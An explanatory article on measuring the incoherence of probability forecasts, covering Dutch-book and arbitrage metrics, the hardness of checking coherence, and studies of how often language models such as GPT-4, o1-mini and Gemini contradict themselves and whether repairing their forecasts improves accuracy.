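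Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

The trader chooses the stakes *b*ᵢ, whose sizes add up to at most 1, to make the lowest of these profits as large as possible. This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximize and all the limits are linear. Its solution gives the largest number *t* such that some allowed set of stakes earns at least *t* in every outcome.

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader's best plan is to sell half a ticket on each event. The trader collects 55 cents, pays out 50, and keeps 5, so the measure is 0.05.

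Andrews and Sarkar take their example from forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day. A model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% that it would be between 0 and 1, and 81.67% that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two forecasts add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the third. A trader can guarantee a profit of 0.0111 by buying a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges and selling a third of a ticket on the whole range.

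This profit also has a meaning that doesn't involve betting. It provably equals the smallest *d* for which the forecasts can be made coherent by changing each by at most *d*. For example, if two forecasts must sum to 1 but are 0.5 and 0.6, changing them to 0.45 and 0.55 makes them coherent. Each changes by 0.05, and any other repair would change at least one of them by more.

The proof treats the bets as a game between the trader and an opponent who picks the outcome. Letting the opponent pick a probability distribution over outcomes changes nothing, because an average of profits is never lower than the lowest one. The minimax theorem then shows that it doesn't matter who chooses first. If the opponent chooses first, the trader's best reply is to put the whole stake on the forecast that differs most from the opponent's distribution, which earns that difference. So the opponent picks the distribution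 that minimizes the largest difference from the forecasts.

This result generalizes the argument that at least one of the two forecasts about Argentina was off by five percentage points or more. The true answers are always coherent, so in any set of forecasts, at least one must be off by at least the guaranteed profit per unit staked. No larger error follows from the forecasts alone. Rounding to four decimal places moves a forecast by at most 0.00005, so by the same result, rounding alone can't produce a guaranteed profit of more than 0.00005 per unit staked.

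A forecaster can be far from coherent and still be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on. Kato gives the example of an event that happens half the time. A forecaster always gives it 0% or 100%, correctly, and always gives its negation 50%. Both kinds of answer match the frequencies perfectly, but every pair of forecasts adds up to 50% or 150%, so the measure is 0.25 each time. It detects that the second answer ignores information the forecaster used for the first.

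### Which contradiction is worse?

Paleka and colleagues compare two pairs of forecasts for an event and its negation. The first pair, 0.5 and 0.6, adds up to 1.1, and the second, 0.89 and 0.01, adds up to 0.9, so both differ from the required total of 1 by 0.1. The figures below are calculated from the formulas above and are not experimental results.

| Measure | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.89 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
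| Arbitrage metric | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Frequentist metric | 0.143 | 0.303 |
| The same in standard deviations, *n* = 400 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Profit per unit staked | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Profit per unit staked gives a difference of one percentage point the same weight at every probability. This suits a user whose losses are proportional to the error in the probability, such as someone who buys a fixed number of tickets.

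The arbitrage metric depends on how much the odds differ. In the second pair, one forecast implies an 11% chance that P won't happen and the other gives 1%, so their estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of 11. An insurer who set prices with these forecasts could charge far too much or far too little. In the first pair, the two chances are 50% and 60%, which differ by a factor of only 1.2. Paleka and colleagues argue that treating the two pairs as equally bad is counterintuitive in many applications.

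The frequentist metric also rates the second pair as worse, but for a different reason. A forecaster with 400 simulations would hardly ever be so far off when an event is nearly certain.

The metric treats extreme probabilities differently only because it uses the logarithmic scoring rule. Paleka and colleagues define their arbitrage metric for any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. If the market maker paid traders according to the Brier score instead, the guaranteed profit on negation would be (*a* + *b* − 1)²/2, which is 0.005 for both pairs in the table.

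The measures can also rank forecasters differently when all the probabilities are near 50%. Suppose two forecasters each answer four pairs of questions. The first gives 60% to both sides of one pair, the second gives 55% to both sides of two pairs, and their other answers are consistent. The average profit per unit staked is 0.025 for both. The average arbitrage profit is about 0.010 for the first and 0.005 for the second, because arbitrage profit grows roughly with the square of the contradiction's size.

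### Older degrees of incoherence

Statisticians divided a Dutch book's profit by the size of the bets long before language models could forecast. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) discuss measuring the size of a bet by the most the forecaster could lose on it, the most the trader could lose, or the stake. To combine several bets, they either add up the sizes or take the largest. Andrews and Sarkar's measure adds up the stakes, which Schervish and colleagues call "neutral/sum".

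The result depends on whose possible losses the certain loss is divided by. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader sells the forecaster one ticket on each event. The forecaster could lose 50 cents on one ticket and 60 on the other, so its certain loss of 10 cents is 9.1% of the 110-cent total. The trader could lose 50 cents on one and 40 on the other, so the same 10 cents are 11.1% of the trader's 90-cent total. With forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, the trader buys rather than sells, but the two percentages are the same.

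If one divides by the forecaster's largest possible loss on a single ticket, the order is the reverse of the arbitrage metric's. The rate is 10/60, or 16.7%, for 0.5 and 0.6, and 10/99, or 10.1%, for 0.89 and 0.01. (These are also arithmetic.)

Dividing by what the forecaster could lose has a serious flaw, because it can give small and large errors the same score. Suppose a forecaster gives an impossible event a 1% chance. The trader charges it one cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the forecaster loses the whole cent, 100% of what it had at risk. It would also have lost 100% if it had given the event a 99% chance. Dividing by the stake instead gives much more sensible scores of 0.01 and 0.99. Schervish and colleagues point out this problem and think that the stake might have the better mathematical properties, but at the time they hadn't found a practical interpretation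 for it. Andrews and Sarkar's result supplies one by showing that the profit per unit staked is the largest change that the best repair needs to make.

A weakness of adding up the stakes is that the score reflects only the worst contradiction. A forecaster that gives 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its negation scores 0.05. If it does the same for ten unrelated events, it still scores 0.05, because the trader must split the same total stake among more bets. Andrews and Sarkar found this in their own data, where the score for two stocks' combined forecasts equaled the larger of their separate scores.

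Limiting each stake separately avoids this. The guaranteed profit then equals the total change needed to make the forecasts coherent, rather than the largest change. If one contradictory pair gives a profit of 0.1, ten such pairs give 1. De Bona and Finger (2015) studied these links between distances and Dutch books in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, and Kato builds on their measure. The philosophical study *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* favors one Dutch-book measure and its corresponding distance.

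De Bona and Finger show that no measure can meet three plausible requirements at once. The measure should be zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent, it should change only slightly when the forecasts change slightly, and it should not depend on forecasts that are not involved in any contradiction. They keep the first two requirements and weaken the third.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) extends the betting approach to forecasts that change over time. As in the expected evidence rule, today's forecast should match the average of the forecasts the forecaster expects to give after learning more. If the two differ by *D*, a trader can take at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of the forecaster's wealth with certainty, or 9.1% for a gap of 0.1.

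### How hard is it to check coherence?

A linear program is easy to solve when the list of outcomes is short. Andrews notes that the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes and events. But the number of outcomes can grow exponentially with the number of events. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and thirty have more than a billion.

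Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's stock return into four ranges, so a forecast for *h* days covers 4ʰ possible outcomes. Four days have 256, but twenty days would have about 1.1 trillion.

The number of outcomes grows more slowly when the events are closely related. Andrews and Sarkar ask about 14 events for a single day, but all are combinations of the same four ranges. A list of questions about whether something will happen by 2030, by 2031 and so on has only one more outcome than it has questions.

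Checking coherence is NP-hard in general. Suppose a forecaster gives a 100% chance to every statement on a list. These forecasts are coherent exactly when some possible outcome makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such an outcome exists is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Any fast method for checking coherence would also solve satisfiability quickly. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) shows that forecasts with any probabilities, not just 100%, are coherent exactly when a corresponding problem in probabilistic satisfiability has a solution.

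If a set of *n* forecasts is coherent, this can always be proved with a probability distribution over at most *n* + 1 outcomes. Anyone can check that the distribution's averages match the forecasts. A Dutch book may be harder to confirm, because that requires showing that the trader doesn't lose in any possible outcome.

Researchers avoid the problem by testing small sets of questions. Each of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules has at most four distinguishable outcomes, and Andrews and Sarkar stop at four days. Testing fewer questions doesn't create false alarms, because a Dutch book against some of the forecasts is also a Dutch book against the whole set. But it can miss contradictions like the one between the three events at 50%, where the forecasts for any two of the events are consistent with each other.

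## How often do language models contradict themselves when they forecast?

Language models often contradict themselves when they forecast, at least if each question is asked in a new conversation. In several tests, they broke simple rules of probability more than half the time. But the rates depend so heavily on the threshold for counting a violation, the rule tested and the questions asked that they don't form a single trend from 2023 to 2026.

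### The 2023 tests

Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, or 1,220 counting the negated, paraphrased and other versions. Each prompt included one worked example and had the model reason before answering.

To test negation, Fluri and colleagues took 175 questions from Autocast, an existing collection, leaving out any that resolved before 2025 because the models might have seen those outcomes in training. To test paraphrasing, they had GPT-4 reword 104 questions three times each. Another 50 questions were about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, with forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The last 51 sets of questions tested whether forecasts followed Bayes' rule. The researchers scored every contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

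| Rule | Question sets | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule, where the difference is only five question sets and could be due to chance. Fluri and colleagues therefore suggest that complicated checks may keep exposing failures even as models improve greatly.

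That may be right, but the table exaggerates the contrast between the rules, because a score of 0.2 means something different for each. On negation, two forecasts count as a strong violation if they add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the gap between P(A | B) P(B) and P(B | A) P(A), so a gap of just over 0.04 is enough. A model strongly violates the rule if its answers put the chance that A and B both happen at 30% calculated one way and 25% the other. There is a reason to take the square root, since products of probabilities tend to be small. Still, GPT-4's average score of 0.25 on Bayes' rule corresponds to a gap of about six percentage points, which is smaller than its average gap of ten on negation.

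The monotonicity threshold is lenient. The score depends only on the order of the five forecasts, and swapping the forecasts for two neighboring years gives a score of 0.05. A model could swap its forecasts for 2025 and 2032 and still pass, with a score of exactly 0.2.

As the control with a single repeated wording showed, chance accounts for less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations.

### Questions that machines write and check

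Writing and filtering questions by hand is slow, so Paleka and colleagues used language models for most of this work and produced thousands of question sets.

They began with ordinary forecasting questions from three sources. They collected more than 500 questions that resolved between May and mid-August 2024 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. GPT-4o filtered out those with vague resolution criteria or a title that didn't match the detailed description, which left 242.

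A model also turned news articles into questions. Most of these questions have the answer "yes", because the article reports that the event happened. To correct for this, a model changed key names and details in the questions but kept the general theme. Perplexity, a search tool, then looked up the true answers, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers' own tests. This produced 2,621 questions, and the researchers used 1,000 of them. Finally, GPT-4o invented 1,000 questions that resolve by or in 2028, so that testers could compare forecasters on events whose outcomes would be unknown for years.

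GPT-4o then built the related questions. For negation, it wrote the opposite of a single question. Rules about two or more events require combining questions, and random combinations can be absurd. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. A model therefore rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each rule. A program set the deadlines. Finally, a model rejected any set of questions that lacked the required logical relation, such as a negation whose resolution criteria weren't the opposite of the original question's.

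Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They tested most of the models on 500 question sets for each of the ten rules, but tested the expensive o1-preview on only 50 per rule. Each model answered every question in a set separately.

### What o1-mini got wrong

The most detailed published results are for o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The table shows the share of question sets on which a trader could guarantee a profit of at least 0.01.

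| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| And-or | 65% | 57% |
| But | 60% | 63% |
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Or | 48% | 48% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| And | 24% | 23% |

The rules at the bottom are easier to satisfy. The "and" rule accepts a range of answers, whereas negation requires one particular number. The consequence rule only requires two forecasts to be in the right order. Two unrelated numbers would fail it about half the time, which makes a failure rate of 27% less impressive.

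The failure rate also varies with the source of the questions. On the conditional rule, the same model failed on 41% of question sets from forecasting sites and 66% of those from news articles. With 200 and 300 question sets, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance.

The negation failure rates of 58% for o1-mini and 10.9% for GPT-4 are not directly comparable, because the newer test uses a much stricter threshold. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation fail the newer test but would easily have passed the 2023 one.

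The average size of the contradictions is a slightly better basis for comparison. The frequentist metric divides the gap by a number no larger than about 0.71, so o1-mini's average of 0.26 on negation means an average gap of at most 19 percentage points. GPT-4's average gap was 10 points. These figures don't show which model was more consistent, because 19 points is only an upper limit and the models answered different questions.

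### Fifteen models on the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar asked models about the next day's return on a stock, a question with no ambiguous wording. They chose 100 stock-date pairs between August and December 2025. For each pair, they gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name, and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a certain range. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session.

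The score is the guaranteed profit per unit staked. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest average of the 15 models, at 0.002, which means at least one of its 14 forecasts was typically off by 0.2 percentage points or more. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199, which is about as bad as giving 70% to both an event and its opposite.

GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions are far smaller than o1-mini's, but its task is much easier to do consistently. A model could avoid contradicting itself by counting how many of the 60 returns fell in each range and reporting those fractions as its probabilities. Most questions about politics or technology have no such table of past cases.

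Even on this task, small changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from an imaginary user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of these notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst ones raised the incoherence score about tenfold. In one of the worst, the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling that the probability is around 70%.

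A note like that could make a model's forecasts inconsistent. Suppose the model would otherwise give an event 30% and its opposite 70%. If the note moves every answer a tenth of the way toward 70%, the forecasts become 34% and 70%, which add up to 104%. The score is then 0.02, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average. A suggestion can also change a coherent forecaster's opinion, but a coherent forecaster who raised the event to 34% would lower its opposite to 66%.

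Useful information didn't always make the forecasts more coherent either. Supplying the count of past returns in each range helped, but telling the model to count them itself made the forecasts much less coherent, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions. Naming the company reduced coherence slightly, and adding a news headline reduced it much more.

Andrews and Sarkar found that models contradicted themselves more on questions that link several events than on the same number of loosely related ones. Inconsistency scores for the more tightly linked sets were about 0.001 higher for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days.

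GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, and averaging the model's answers removed only a little of it.

### One conversation or several

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, published in October 2026, shows that how often a model contradicts itself depends heavily on whether it can see its earlier answers. The study tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. It used questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions about future events, and new variants of those questions.

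Of the 30 scenarios, ten tested paraphrases, ten tested the consequence rule and ten tested negation.

When models answered each question in a separate conversation, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Gemini also put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the chance of no blockade or quarantine at 88%.

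When the questions followed one another in a single conversation, Gemini failed only three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma only one. Andrews and Sarkar similarly found that asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt reduced its incoherence to about the level that rounding would produce.

So these models can apply the rules when they are given the related questions together. This is only limited reassurance, because a model that has just given 35% can answer the opposite question by subtracting from 100%, without making a new forecast about Taiwan. The second answer then repeats any error in the first. And people usually ask about a blockade only once, so they get whichever number that conversation happens to produce.

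The rates above 50% also come from a very strict count. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats any deviation as a violation, so forecasts of 50% and 51% would fail if they should be equal, and the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary. Each consequence scenario used six thresholds, which make 15 pairs, and failed if even one pair was reversed. These figures can't be compared with o1-mini's.

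Splitting questions among several models creates a similar problem. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a system forecasting which kind of company would have the largest US initial public offering by an AI startup in 2026. Each of four models was asked about one of the four possible answers, and their probabilities added up to 250%. Across 1,876 question sets, combining the forecasts of four models produced incoherence in 33% to 94% of cases. The problem was worst for lists of outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100% and mildest for the "and" rule. These rates measure incoherence between different models' forecasts rather than self-contradiction, because Kotawala first made each model's own forecasts coherent.

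### Do newer models, larger models or longer reasoning help?

The improvement from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4 suggested that contradictions might fade as models got better. Later results don't show a steady decline.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's tests, although it was more than a year old. It beat newer and more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One possible reason is that they used each provider's default reasoning setting, so some models may have reasoned much more than others. The ranking might also change with other kinds of questions.

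Larger models aren't always more consistent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual claims rather than forecasts. Their probabilities were nearly coherent as long as the question format stayed the same. When a claim was negated or the format changed, a bettor could use the inconsistencies to guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The worst results came from the 7-billion-parameter model on facts it was unsure of. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its largest model is very small by current standards.

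Dragonevskiy also argues that scale alone can't remove some contradictions. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it tend to write more formally. A perfect predictor of text will then give the claim a higher probability after a formal question than after a casual one, say 60% and 40%, because the style is evidence about who is writing, though not about whether the claim is true. Training on more of the same text would only make the model match those percentages more exactly. But the argument applies to models trained purely to predict text, and the chat models in these tests were trained further in ways that could reduce the effect.

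Training a model to forecast better has had mixed effects on its consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B on Paleka and colleagues' question sets before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting. The average arbitrage profit against the model fell by 15% overall. It fell by 75% on the "and" rule and 67% on the consequence rule, but rose by 46% on negation, from 0.043 to 0.063. Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that widely used ways of estimating a model's confidence systematically break the conditions for coherence even when they look well calibrated.

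Longer reasoning helps when there is something to calculate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* includes an invented protein-identification task whose prompt contains every probability the model needs. After one measurement, Bayes' rule gives one protein a 96.7% chance. Gemma 4 answered 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with it. Reasoning also brought all three models much closer to Bayes' rule in a game of 20 Questions, which tested whether a model updated in line with its own earlier probabilities.

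A forecast about Taiwan is different because no formula leads from the prompt to the answer. A model may think of different considerations in two separate conversations and give different numbers, however long it reasons in each. Gemini and Gemma both used reasoning in the tests with separate conversations and still contradicted themselves. o1-mini did worse than GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that answered directly. On questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini's average arbitrage profit was 0.07 for both negation and paraphrases. A chart in Paleka and colleagues' paper puts GPT-4o-mini at around 0.04 for negation and below 0.02 for paraphrases.

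### Are some of the questions faulty?

A consistency violation proves an error only if the questions are related in the way the tester assumes. The full list of questions in *From Prompts to Posteriors* includes several that aren't related that way.

One pair of questions asks whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. If he resigned, both answers could be no, so a good forecaster's probabilities might add up to less than 100%. In another pair, Nvidia's stock closing below $100 counts as the same event as dipping below $100, but the price can dip during the day and recover before the close.

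A third pair of questions covers whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots and whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking should be at least as likely. Qwen gave 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down, which is consistent. But Gemini gave 30% and 35%, and Gemma gave 60% and 70%, so both contradicted themselves even when the two terms are distinguished.

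At least two of the ten paraphrase pairs are therefore unsound. If a model failed six of the ten, including these two, removing them would lower its failure rate from 60% to 50% (four of eight). The difference matters for a precise rate but doesn't change the general finding.

Automatic question sets have the same weakness, because the model that verifies them can miss a subtle difference in the resolution criteria. Kotawala's results, which draw partly on Paleka and colleagues' question sets, may show this. If the recorded outcomes fit a rule, adjusting forecasts to fit it should improve their Brier score on average. The improvement was clear for negation, "and" and lists of exclusive outcomes, but for "or" it was so small that it could have been chance. Kotawala attributes this to a small fraction of "or" questions whose recorded outcomes don't fit the rule. Either faulty questions or mistakes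 in recording outcomes would cause this mismatch. A small fraction of questions can't account for o1-mini's 48% failure rate on "or", though it may have inflated the rate.

The stock-return tests are the strongest evidence that faulty questions aren't the main cause of the contradictions. They ask about ranges of numbers, which have exact logical relations, so no reading of the questions makes Mistral Small 3.2's answers coherent. The Taiwan questions are almost as clear, since they differ only by a "NOT" and their probabilities should add up to 100%. Gemini's added up to 123%, Qwen's to 110% and Gemma's to 95%.

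### How good are AI forecasters compared with people?

When Fluri and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, they thought language models were probably worse forecasters than humans. The models were stand-ins for superhuman systems that didn't exist yet.

The gap has since narrowed, but the evidence that AI has overtaken the best humans is weak. Andrews and Sarkar, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, write that ensembles, which combine the forecasts of several models, now rival groups of humans. An ensemble can rival a group without beating its best members.

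Vaticinus Research (2026) is much more skeptical. It analyzed 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026, and found that models' forecasts added almost no information beyond the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. They added no more in 2026 than in 2024. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, added at least ten times as much. The study is a self-published preprint, and its human comparison uses only one round, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

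The two claims are compatible. A model that repeats the market price will have about the same Brier score as the market, so it can rival a crowd of humans without any information the crowd lacks. Neither claim implies that AI forecasters are better than the best humans, so AI is not yet superhuman at forecasting the way it is at chess.

The violation rates may not describe the best AI forecasters either, because they mostly come from single models answering without access to current news. Paleka and colleagues wanted to test a stronger system that looks up news articles before forecasting, but they couldn't run it because the news service it depended on had withdrawn access.

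## Are more consistent forecasters more accurate, and does enforcing consistency help?

Among language models, more consistent forecasters have usually been more accurate. But making a forecaster more consistent has seldom made it much better at the questions people want answered. A theorem guarantees that removing contradictions improves a forecaster's total score on all the related questions, although the score on any one of them can get worse.

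### What the theorem guarantees

Replacing the forecasts of 50% and 40% for Argentina with 45% and 45% improved the average Brier score whatever happened in the tournament. De Finetti showed that any incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced with a coherent set that has a better total Brier score in every possible outcome. In 2009, Predd and colleagues extended this result to a wide class of scoring rules that reward honest forecasts.

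The proof for the Brier score again treats forecasts as points in space, where the coherent ones fill a shape without dents and each possible outcome is a corner. Let *q* be the forecaster's point, *c* the nearest coherent point, and *w* the corner for what actually happens. The angle at *c* between the lines to *q* and to *w* is therefore at least a right angle, and it follows from Pythagoras' theorem that

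|*q* − *w*|² ≥ |*c* − *w*|² + |*q* − *c*|².

The squared distance to *w* is the sum of the squared errors, and the Brier score is their average. Moving from *q* to *c* therefore reduces the sum by at least the squared distance between them. For Argentina, both forecasts move by 0.05, so the sum falls by at least 0.005 and the Brier score over the two questions by at least 0.0025. The score falls by exactly 0.0025 if Argentina wins the cup or goes out in the group stage.

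Dragonevskiy points out that the argument also works for partial repairs. If someone makes the probabilities of each event and its negation add up to 100% but leaves other contradictions in place, the total score still improves in every outcome.

The guaranteed improvement is often small because it depends on the square of the change. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation must each fall by 0.05 to be consistent, which improves their average Brier score by 0.0025. Most of the language models discussed below scored between 0.14 and 0.24, so correcting a ten-percentage-point inconsistency on every pair might improve a model's score by only 1% or 2%.

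The theorem compares a forecaster only with a repaired version of itself, so experiments are needed to determine whether consistent forecasters are more accurate than inconsistent ones.

### Coherent people

In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues studied this question in human forecasters. They asked each person several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent. They then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people whose original answers had been more coherent. The combined forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

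Giving coherent people more weight helps only if they tend to be more accurate. But the 30% figure includes the effects of both repair and weighting, so it overstates how well coherence alone predicts a person's accuracy.

### The correlation among language models

Paleka and colleagues tested their forecasters on questions that had already resolved to compare each forecaster's consistency violations with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

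| Rule | Arbitrage, forecasting sites | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, forecasting sites | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
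| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

With all rules combined, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is moderate to strong, ranging from 0.49 to 0.85. The correlations for individual rules vary far more. On questions from news articles, models that violated the negation rule more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

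These correlations are imprecise because they come from very few forecasters. The published charts show 14 forecasters for the questions from forecasting sites and 12 for the news questions, and several are the same model with and without written reasoning. Even if we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.95 for the highest overall correlation, 0.85, and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for the lowest, 0.49. The −0.36 correlation for negation could easily be due to chance.

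The 0.92 for the conditional rule is the highest of 40 correlations, so luck probably contributed to it. But luck alone is unlikely to explain why the conditional rule also correlated strongly with accuracy in the other three columns, as did the double conditional and "and" rules. Paleka and colleagues conclude that rules about conditional probability are the best guide to accuracy. The expected evidence rule, which also uses conditional probabilities, is an exception, with correlations ranging from −0.11 to 0.77.

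### What else could explain the correlation?

A more capable model may be better at both forecasting and logic, without either skill helping the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. For comparison, they correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for those from news articles. The overall consistency measures correlated more strongly with Brier scores in all four comparisons.

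This suggests that consistency checks measure something about forecasting that a knowledge test doesn't. However, with only 12 to 14 forecasters, the difference between 0.55 and 0.62 is too small to be meaningful, and even the difference between 0.55 and 0.85 is uncertain. MMLU is also only one measure of ability, and Paleka and colleagues had to use the nearest available test result for some forecasters. A better test would compare forecasters of equal ability.

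The researchers excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. One of these was Llama 3.1 8B without written reasoning. They argue that including such weak forecasters would have unfairly favored their hypothesis, presumably because these models are both inaccurate and inconsistent. The exclusion therefore probably lowered the correlations, and the results apply only to forecasters that beat chance.

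In Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return tests, ranking 15 models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (rank correlation 0.91). The models' accuracy varied little, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but their incoherence scores varied by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy.

Some of this correlation follows from the theorem, because contradictions add to the Brier score. Repairing the forecasts of Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, would have improved its score by at least 0.003, about a seventh of the gap between the most and least accurate models.

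Another part of the correlation between coherence and accuracy may come from memorization, since several of the 15 models have training data from after the test period. Andrews and Sarkar note that a model that had memorized the returns would be perfectly coherent. It would also be accurate, so memorization could produce the correlation even in models that can't forecast.

This is part of a wider problem with testing forecasters on past events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can reach a model in many ways, and that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting. Two of them, Paleka and Tramèr, also worked on the study that reported the correlations. That study used only events from after every model's training data ended, which reduces the risk of memorization. But the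 end dates differ, so a more capable model can score worse than a weaker one with more recent data.

Consistency may also be less closely related to accuracy outside forecasting. Raj and colleagues (2023), cited by Paleka and colleagues, found little or no correlation between consistency on paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model can be consistent but inaccurate if it gives the same false answer to every paraphrase of a question.

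### Asking a model to be consistent

If consistency itself improves forecasts, making a model more consistent should make it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues began with the simpler question of whether improving a model on one consistency check improves it on others. This matters for training because developers want a model to be consistent in general but can train it on only a limited number of checks.

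They told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to begin each answer by writing the opposite question, and then to answer both together. A model given either question in a pair should then reason about the same two questions. In a separate test, they told the models to rewrite the question in a standard form and answer that version, hoping that different wordings would lead to the same standard question. The table shows the share of strong violations.

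| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, standard form | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, standard form | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

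Having GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo write the opposite question reduced negation violations in both, but made both less consistent on paraphrases. On Bayes' rule, GPT-4 became less consistent and GPT-3.5-turbo more consistent. Having the models rewrite the question in a standard form didn't help even with paraphrases. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the models didn't always produce the same standard question and that the instructions may have been confusing.

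The side effects on GPT-4 were small in absolute terms. Its negation violations fell from 19 pairs to 5, while its paraphrase and Bayes violations each rose by five question sets, and those increases could be chance. The large improvement on negation didn't spread to the other rules. Fluri and colleagues didn't measure accuracy because most of the questions had not resolved.

### ArbitrageForecaster

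Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that repairs a model's forecasts automatically. With the negation rule, it works as follows:

1. It writes the opposite of the user's question.
2. It asks the model both questions separately.
3. It finds the consistent pair of probabilities that gives a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers.
4. It returns the new probability for the user's question.

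The third step is the calculation behind the arbitrage metric. If the model answers 50% and 60%, the user receives about 45%.

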